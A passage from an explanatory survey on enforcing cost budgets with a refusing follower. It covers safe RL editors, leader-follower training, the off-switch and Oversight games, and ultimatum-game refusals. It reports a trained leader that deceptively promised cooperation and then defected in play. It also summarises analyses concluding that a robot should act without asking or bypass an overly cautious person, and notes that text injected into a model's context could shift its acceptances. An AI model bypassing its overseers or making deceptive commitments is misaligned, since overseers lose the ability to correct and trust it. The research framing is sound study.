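This payoff contains no budget. If the courier's supervisor could pay a fee to turn a fast trip into a slow one, he would prevent a cost of 2 each time. He would slow down every fast trip if the fee were below 2 and none if it were above 2. The courier could end up with two fast trips only if the fee were exactly 2, which would leave the supervisor indifferent. The fee has the same weakness as the fixed price. It works better when actions differ in how much harm they do, because it then stops large harms and lets small ones pass, but it still doesn't limit the total.

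Mguni and colleagues compared their method with six standard ones in three small simulated environments. In the first, the agent chooses a route through a one-way network. Reaching the goal adds 100 to its score, each step subtracts 5, and each stop in an unsafe zone has a one-in-two chance of doing 100 units of harm. The best safe route scores 70. Their method found it faster than the others, some of which took the shorter route through the unsafe zone. In Lunar Lander, where the agent had to land a spacecraft without drifting too far sideways, the method had the highest score and the lowest harm over five training runs. It also did the least harm in Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares.

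The Safety Agent can also supervise an already trained policy. Mguni and colleagues paired it with a route planner that ignored danger and with an unsafe learned policy, and both pairs solved the task safely. Their convergence theorems concern a Safety Agent that learns against a given task policy. In theory, the agent can decide when to intervene by comparing the estimated values of intervening and not intervening, but learning these values together with the decision was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained a separate network to decide.

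Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train a second agent that adjusts a proposed action instead of replacing it. They object that the two agents in DESTA hardly cooperate. Their editor weighs the reward lost through an adjustment against $\lambda$ times the expected cost, and the training algorithm raises or lowers $\lambda$ to meet a target rate of violations. The budget is thus again enforced through a weight on cost. Slowing down one of the courier's fast trips would lose 2 in reward and save 2 in cost, so this editor would slow down all of them if $\lambda$ were above 1 and none if it were below 1.

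The tests consisted of twelve tasks in which a simulated robot moves among obstacles and two car races. Agents could violate the safety rules only once in 2,000 steps on average, a rate fifty times lower than in the original robot benchmark. Yu and colleagues trained each method nine times per task and scored it by

$$\min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{\text{target violation rate}}{\text{actual violation rate}}\Bigr\}\times\frac{\text{reward or success rate}}{\text{the same measure for an unconstrained agent}}.$$

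| Method | Average score over 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| Safety editor | 1.10 |
| Single agent with an adjustable price and a policy network of twice the size | 0.67 |
| FOCOPS, another method with an adjustable price | 0.11 |
| PPO with an adjustable price | 0.04 |
| Unconstrained agent | 0.03 |

The second method had about as much network capacity as the two agents together, so size alone doesn't explain the editor's advantage. On some tasks the editor's violation rate was up to 200 times lower than the unconstrained agent's, with similar success. The editor's average score somewhat overstates its performance, because a few of its scores are far above 1. Its best score, 1.78, came from a task in which the unconstrained agent succeeded less often than the editor even though it had no limits. In the race with obstacles the editor scored only 0.57, although this was still the best result.

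How the editor intervened also affected performance. In the robot tasks, an editor that replaced actions outright earned less reward than one that adjusted them. In the races, an editor that tried to keep its actions numerically close to the proposed ones did much worse than one that tried to preserve their expected reward.

The editor has to learn what is unsafe from violations, so it can meet the target only after some training. Even then, its violation rate sometimes rose above the target. Very low rates are also hard to verify. If violations are independent, an agent with twice the permitted rate still has a 14% chance of completing 2,000 steps without a violation.

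Editing can preserve more reward than refusal. If the courier proposed four fast trips, a good editor could slow down two of them, while the follower would refuse the whole plan. But a good editor must know which safer action to take instead, whereas a follower only needs to judge the plan. The first agent also doesn't have to become safe, because the editor can keep correcting it. If the editor fails, nothing in the first agent's payoff discourages violations.

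### Training a leader and a follower

Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, trained pairs of simulated cars, a leader and a follower that responds to it. Each car has its own limit on expected cost. In the first scenario, the leader drives on a main road and the follower joins from a side road. Each car earns a reward of 2 for keeping its speed within a set range. The first to cross a finish line earns 10 and the second earns 5. A car that collides incurs a cost of 5.

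To choose an action, the algorithm lists the possible pairs of actions and excludes those whose estimated cost exceeds a car's limit. It then finds the leader's best action among the rest, taking the follower's response into account. After training, the cars always merged safely. Cars trained with an earlier leader-follower method that had no cost limits still had about a 10% chance of colliding.

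Zheng and Gu developed a second version for continuous steering and acceleration that uses adjustable penalties instead of listing every action. At an intersection, it earned about as much reward as MACPO, a leading safe-learning method, and was slightly safer. On a racetrack, it earned several times as much reward as the alternatives, none of which became very safe.

These results show that leader-follower training can be combined with limits on cost. But the algorithm imposes each car's limit directly, as in a CMDP, and the follower can't refuse the leader's plan. So the experiments don't show whether the follower's own interests could keep the leader within a budget.

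The convergence proof for the first version also relies on an unstated assumption that fails in the accept-or-refuse game. The theorem requires the agents to try every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rate to fall at a suitable pace, and every state to have at least one safe action. Its proof also assumes that the equilibrium gives the leader more than any other pair of safe strategies would. The courier has no limit of her own, so she would most like the follower to accept four fast trips, which would give her 12. He refuses them, so the equilibrium gives her 8. The proof also treats the values of actions as entries in a table, whereas the cars estimate them with neural networks.

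#### Language-model agents

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) applies leader-follower training to agents built on large language models. A controller leads by setting a quality target and a subsidy that hides part of the cost of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from the follower. The follower then decides how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed to make the next prompt and how much to use tools. The leader therefore limits the cost while the follower does the spending, which reverses the roles in the accept-or-refuse game. Neither player can refuse.

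The main experiment compared five strategies over 300 turns, 60 for each. The best compromise used an average of 581 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than a cautious fixed policy. Another language model scored its quality at 0.894, compared with 0.899 for the fixed policy. The difference was not statistically significant, but Wang points out that the test was not designed to show that the two were equally good.

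The learned incentives did not keep the agent within safe settings on their own. Before correction, this controller chose, 79.7% of the time, at least one setting in a range that Wang had marked as risky. The final version forces every setting into a fixed safer range, so the figure is zero by construction. The correction was necessary partly because the simulator used in training was inaccurate. It predicted an average of 827 tokens where the real system used 347, and its quality predictions had almost no correlation with the real scores.

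The paper's guarantees depend on several conditions:

- An equilibrium exists if the players' options form closed and bounded sets, their payoffs vary continuously, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.
- The follower's response changes smoothly with the leader's signal if his payoff is smooth and curved enough to have a single, well-defined peak.
- Forcing the settings into a safer range costs the leader little in a given turn if the change is small and her payoff is not too sensitive to it.
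- A policy trained in the simulator remains close to an equilibrium in the real system if the players' values in the two differ little for every policy considered.

The experiments do not measure the errors in the last condition, and Wang warns that because the simulator predicts poorly, there is no reason to assume the errors are small. For the leader, the condition must hold after the follower has responded anew to each policy. Keeping the error in the follower's payoff small does not ensure this, because in the accept-or-refuse game even a small error can turn an acceptance in the simulator into a refusal in the real system. This jump in the follower's response also rules out the second guarantee.

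### A follower who responds too quickly

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that training the leader against a follower who always responds perfectly to her current policy can fail. Their example is a repeated game in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. The table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
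| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The leader's best commitment is to cooperate first and then copy the follower's previous move. The follower would lose 2 in almost every round by always defecting, but only 1 by cooperating, so he cooperates and the leader gets 0. This works only if she is willing to punish a defection, which lowers her payoff by 1 in the round when she does it.

She has no way to learn the value of this threat. When her policy includes it, the follower never defects, so she never gets to punish him. Otherwise he defects in every round whatever she does, and she gets −2 if she cooperates after a defection and −3 if she punishes it. If she learns from these payoffs, she learns not to punish and ends up losing 2 per round.

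The theorem covers two basic learning methods. Tabular Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and policy gradient makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. In an experiment with a similar game, step-by-step learners failed in the same way. An evolutionary method succeeded because it compares the total rewards of whole policies and doesn't need to evaluate individual actions.

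The courier can run into the same problem. Suppose she goes fast with the same probability on every trip, starting at 10%, and the follower responds at once to the exact probability. He accepts, and she finds that each fast trip earns 2 more than a slow one. She raises the probability until it passes one half, at which point he refuses and she earns nothing. She then has no new trips to learn from, and on her past trips going fast always earned more.

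#### Asking before playing

Gerstgrasser and Parkes solve this by making the follower's questions part of the leader's training. At the start of each run, the follower asks the leader what she would do in various states and works out his response from her answers. The two then play the game, and she is rewarded only for this part. If she answers that she would punish a defection, she can see that cooperation follows for the whole run. Under this method, the courier would say how she intends to make each of the four trips, hear whether the follower accepts, and then make them. She could then learn that answering "slow" leads to acceptance.

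They also prove that the leader's task becomes a standard single-agent learning problem if the follower bases its response only on the answers to questions about the leader's policy. To save time, they first trained a follower against random leaders until it could respond well to any set of answers, then trained the leader against it. On twelve repeated games with ten rounds each, this came close to the best possible result in about 50,000 steps. Balaguer and colleagues reported similar results with another method after 1.28 billion steps. These games have only five states, so five questions reveal the leader's whole policy. Revealing the policy of a robot controlled by a neural network would take far more questions.

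The leader must also act in the game as it said it would. In one experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave the leader an extra input that showed whether it was answering questions or playing. The leader learned to promise that it would copy the follower's moves, and then defected in every real round. The follower cooperated because it believed the answers, and the leader earned more than it could have honestly. A neural network could learn to do the same if its input included a step counter.

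The commitment assumption can fail this way in training. To prevent this, the designer has to make the follower's questions indistinguishable from real play or force the leader to carry out her stated plan.

The follower must also finish learning before the leader's reward starts to count. In a simple coordination game, a leader who received reward while the follower was still learning sometimes settled on the wrong choice. Similarly, a follower who has not yet learned to refuse would accept four fast trips from the courier, and the courier would learn to take advantage of this.

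### Errors in the follower's estimate

A trained follower doesn't know the exact cost of a plan, so it has to act on an estimate. Let $\hat u(\pi)$ be its estimate of the slack, and suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\bigl|\hat u(\pi)-(\nu-V_c(\pi))\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

The follower accepts when $\hat u(\pi)\ge 0$. The true slack is then at least $-\varepsilon$, so

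$$V_c(\pi)\le\nu+\varepsilon.$$

An error of $\varepsilon$ can therefore raise the cost above the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. If the follower also has to learn the value of refusing, the error in that estimate adds to the possible excess.

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the courier might get approval for two fast trips and a one-in-four chance of a third. This plan costs 4.5 on average and earns 8.5. If she can't randomise, a third fast trip raises the cost to 6, which the follower will accept only if the error is at least 2. But the follower might also refuse two fast trips, because any underestimate of that plan's slack makes it look negative.

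The designer can keep every accepted plan within the budget by having the follower accept only when its estimate of the slack is at least $\varepsilon$. But the leader can be sure of acceptance only if her true slack is at least $2\varepsilon$. A courier who can randomise loses $2\varepsilon$ in reward, or 1 when $\varepsilon=0.5$, by leaving this much slack.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large one. If the follower underestimates the cost of every step by $\eta$ in endless discounted play, its estimate of the total is too low by

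$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\cdots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $100\eta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Low budgets leave little room for this. With the same discount factor, the safety editor's limit of one violation in 2,000 steps amounts to a total budget of only 0.05. Yu and colleagues adjusted their price by counting violations in recent runs, partly because learned estimates of total cost are usually inaccurate.

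A follower with a reliable simulator could estimate the cost by running the plan many times. When the courier tosses a fair coin before each trip, the standard deviation of the cost is 2, so the average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.2. The follower needs four times as many runs to halve the error.

The follower must also prevent the leader from resubmitting a plan until it passes by luck. Suppose the courier proposes to go fast with probability 0.55 on each trip, which costs 4.4 on average. The follower runs the plan 100 times and accepts if the average cost is at most 4. The plan has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, but if the courier can resubmit it for a fresh test each time, 28 attempts give her an even chance of approval. The follower can prevent this by combining the new runs with those from earlier tests.

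## People as the player who can refuse

The follower in the budget game enforces the limit because a designer chose his payoff for that purpose. A person supervising a machine already has preferences, which may have little to do with a budget. Researchers have modelled how people and machines can share control when the player who can refuse has a different payoff, and bargaining experiments show how people refuse in practice.

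### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that decides whether to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

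| Robot's choice | Person would switch it off | Person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 on average. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when $U$ is 3, so waiting is worth 1.8. In general, waiting for such a person is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max\{U,0\}]$, which is never less than the robot could get by acting or switching itself off, and is strictly more if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

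If the robot were certain that $U$ was 3, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would lose if the person might stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty should defer only to a person who always chooses correctly.

An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes by the person. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $1.8-2.6e$ in the example, which is more than 1 only if $e$ is below about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

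They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $h(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's answer depends on $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A designer can therefore encourage deference by making the robot less certain. In simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

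*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Its calculation implies that the robot should act without asking if the person would lose more by stopping good actions than he would save by stopping bad ones. In the example, a very cautious person stops every bad action and half the good ones. He prevents an average loss of 0.8 but gives up an average gain of 0.9, so the robot should bypass him.

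In the budget game, the plans the follower refuses would earn the courier more, so she would always bypass him if she could. The robot accepts the person's control only because it shares his aims and can learn from his answer.

#### When the robot has private information

The person in the off-switch game knows everything needed to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0 to both.

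| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user benefits most when the assistant sometimes acts without asking him.

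Garber and colleagues prove that telling the user more, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In some games, the best assistant asks less often when the user is better informed. A supervisor who receives better reports on a machine's work may therefore have fewer chances to refuse.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game has only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated oversight of an AI system whose underlying policy stays fixed. At each step, this policy proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person chooses to oversee. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

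Their main guarantee applies to Markov potential games. In such a game a single function $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever player $i$ changes policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the other player's policy $\pi_j$ stays the same,

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_j)-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_j)-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

Each player's value is then $\Phi$ plus a remainder that only the other player can affect. If the AI switches from asking to playing in one state without lowering its own value, $\Phi$ does not fall either. Overman and Bayati also assume that the person's remainder does not fall when the AI asks less, because answering questions is a burden. The person's value therefore cannot fall when the AI gains autonomy in this way.

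The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, but then the guarantee is obvious, since whatever helps one helps the other. If each player's reward also has a private part of at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the person's discounted return by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is $400\kappa$, so even small differences can matter.

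The courier's game does not meet the condition. Suppose the follower has accepted two fast trips. The courier gains 4 by switching to four fast trips, and the follower then gains 4 by refusing. The courier can then go back to two fast trips, and the follower to accepting, each with no change in their own payoff. The players are back where they started, but $\Phi$ would have had to rise by 8, which is impossible.

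Overman and Bayati also describe a version closer to the budget game, in which the person can oversee only by shutting the system down. A shutdown gives both players 0, and the person loses $c$ whenever the AI asks. Suppose the proposed action is worth $v_A$ to the AI and $v_H$ to the person, and the person oversees with probability $q$. If the AI plays instead of asking, it gains $qv_A$ and the person gains $qv_H+c$. When $v_H\ge v_A$, as Overman and Bayati require, the person benefits whenever the AI does. They treat this version as a potential game too, although with a single decision it is one only if $v_A=v_H$. The guarantee holds either way, but it does not cover the courier, because her plan of two fast trips is worth 8 to her and 0 to the follower.

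#### Two experiments with simulated people

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a policy to cross a grid and then put lava across its usual route in three places. The simulated person recognised immediate danger but did not know the goal, so he replaced unsafe moves with random safe ones. The players shared a reward with a large penalty for entering lava and small ones for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players learned to limit asking and overseeing to 28.2% of steps.

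The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the person. Over ten training runs, the AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky states on average, and the simulated person oversaw in 99.8%. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

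Two models can therefore learn when to coordinate if they share a reward. But researchers wrote the second player's payoff, as they did for the trained safety agents in the previous section. A human supervisor might value the task differently or tire of answering questions.

### A machine that refuses commands

Guide dogs learn to disobey a command that would lead their handler into traffic. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this with a human leader and a machine follower. The leader can recognise commands that take her straight to the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader gives another command.

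The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower gets 1 for refusing a harmful command and −1 for refusing a harmless one. In a single round, it should therefore refuse exactly the harmful commands.

Over many rounds, a follower with this payoff can gain from the leader's harmful commands. Hornig and Mirsky define a safety trap as a set of states in which no command reaches the goal and every harmless command leads to another state in the set. The leader stays safe there but never reaches the goal, and the follower collects another point each time the leader gives a harmful command.

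Hornig and Mirsky argue that optimal play always reaches the goal if it is reachable, because the leader can keep repeating a command that leads there until the follower obeys. But she can do this only if she recognises such a command. Suppose she is two steps from the goal and chooses at random among three commands she cannot tell apart. Two are harmful, and the third leads to a state from which she can reach the goal. A follower that refuses only harmful commands scores two points on average before she chooses the third command. One that refuses everything averages a third of a point per command forever. With discounting, refusing everything scores more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.75.

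The remedy is to penalize the follower for harm it allows instead of rewarding it for each harmful command it refuses. The budget game avoids the problem because refusal always gives the follower a payoff of 0, however bad the plan.

| Game | Payoff of the player who can refuse | When that player decides | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget game | The plan's slack if he accepts, 0 if he refuses | Once, after seeing the whole policy | Ends the process |
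| Off-switch game | The action's value to him, which the robot shares | After the robot announces an action | Stops the action, if the robot has waited |
| Oversight Game | A reward similar or identical to the AI's, less the cost of oversight | At every step, at the same time as the AI | Replaces the action or shuts the system down, if the AI has asked |
| Intelligent Disobedience Game | 1 for refusing harmful commands, −1 for refusing harmless ones | After every command | Leaves everything as it was |

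### How people refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, just as the budget follower accepts any plan with positive slack.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of offers.

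That average understates how often people refuse poor offers, because most proposers avoid making them. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, participants refused 42% of extremely unfair offers, 13% of moderately unfair ones and 1% of fair ones. Participants in *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism* refused much more often, rejecting 88.1% of offers of 1 euro out of 10, 75.8% of offers of 2 euros and 56.7% of offers of 3 euros.

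Larger sums make people less willing to refuse, but the share they are offered matters more. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that increasing the total by 48% reduces refusals only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. They also found that refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state their lowest acceptable offer in advance. A supervisor who sets a rule beforehand may therefore be stricter than one who judges an actual plan.

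#### A budget enforced by someone who minds inequality

One explanation for these refusals is that people dislike getting less than others. In a standard model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a follower who receives $x_F$ when the leader receives the larger amount $x_L$ values the outcome at

$$x_F-\alpha\,(x_L-x_F).$$

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined estimates from 40 articles and found a mean $\alpha$ of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. In the ultimatum game, a responder with this mean $\alpha$ refuses any offer below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, or about 24% of the money.

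The same preference would tighten the courier's budget. If her plan costs $c$, she earns $4+c$ and the follower gets $4-c$, so she is ahead by $2c$. If he measures both payoffs on the same scale, he accepts when

$$4-c-2\alpha c\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\le\frac{4}{1+2\alpha}.$$

At the mean $\alpha$, the limit is about 2.07, which allows one fast trip instead of two. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, he refuses even one fast trip.

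The designer could raise the follower's payment for accepting from 4 to about 6.55, just enough to make a follower with the mean $\alpha$ accept two fast trips. But a follower who cares only about his own payoff would then accept three, at a cost of 6. The higher payment is safe only if the designer knows the follower's $\alpha$, which varies widely between people. About 40% of the separate estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected were zero or negative. A follower with a negative $\alpha$ is pleased when the courier gets further ahead, and at $\alpha=-0.25$ he would accept all four fast trips.

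In ultimatum experiments, no offer leaves the responder worse off than refusal, so every offer corresponds to a plan within the budget. People still refuse some offers, which shows that they can be too strict, but the experiments don't test how reliably people refuse plans that exceed the budget.

#### Refusals that depend on more than the offer

A follower with a fixed $\alpha$ judges each plan by its payoffs, but real responders also consider what else the proposer could have done. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, participants refused an 8-to-2 split most often when the proposer could have offered an equal one. Similarly, a supervisor might accept two fast trips if the only alternative was four, but refuse them if the courier could have made every trip slowly, so no single limit on cost would describe his decisions.

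People's willingness to refuse also depends on whether refusal affects the other player. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* found that participants refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but only 6.5% in a version where refusal could not hurt the proposer. People seem to refuse partly to deny the proposer an unfair gain, so a supervisor may be less willing to refuse at a loss to itself if the leader loses nothing.

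Practice does not make people behave like the follower in the proof. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers on repeated play and found that experienced responders refused low offers more often and high offers less often. People were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. A courier who begins with very cheap plans may therefore be less likely to get a more expensive plan accepted later, even one within the budget.

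### Language models as responders

Researchers have begun to put language models in the responder's place. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) both ask a model for the smallest part of $100 that it would accept. People are stricter when asked this way. The model also receives no money, so its answer depends on its training and the prompt, and may not predict how it would act as a supervisor.

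A model's threshold can also change with its context. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards an emotion, then offered them a range of unfair splits. Most models refused more often when steered towards sadness or disgust than in a neutral condition, as people do in similar experiments. The paper suggests that models may have learned this pattern from published descriptions of the game. This is a risk for a budget, because a leader who writes some of the text a model reads could change which plans it accepts.

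People seem willing to let models refuse for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged a model's refusals on someone's behalf no less appropriate than a person's own refusals. They also judged refusing a low offer equally appropriate whether a model or a person had made it. These are judgements about what is acceptable, but they suggest that fairness norms could also influence a supervisor whose leader is a machine.

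Before relying on a person or a model to enforce a budget, a designer could test the follower with plans just below and just above the limit. She could then change the leader's reward while keeping each plan's cost the same. If the answers change, the follower is enforcing something other than the budget. She should also vary the surrounding text when testing a model, and the order of the plans when testing a person.

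These tests assume that the follower's refusal will take effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which people did stop a system, when the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures its earlier tests had missed. It later restored limited access and added monitoring of whole runs. OpenAI also warns that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a designer cannot assume that a refusal will take effect.
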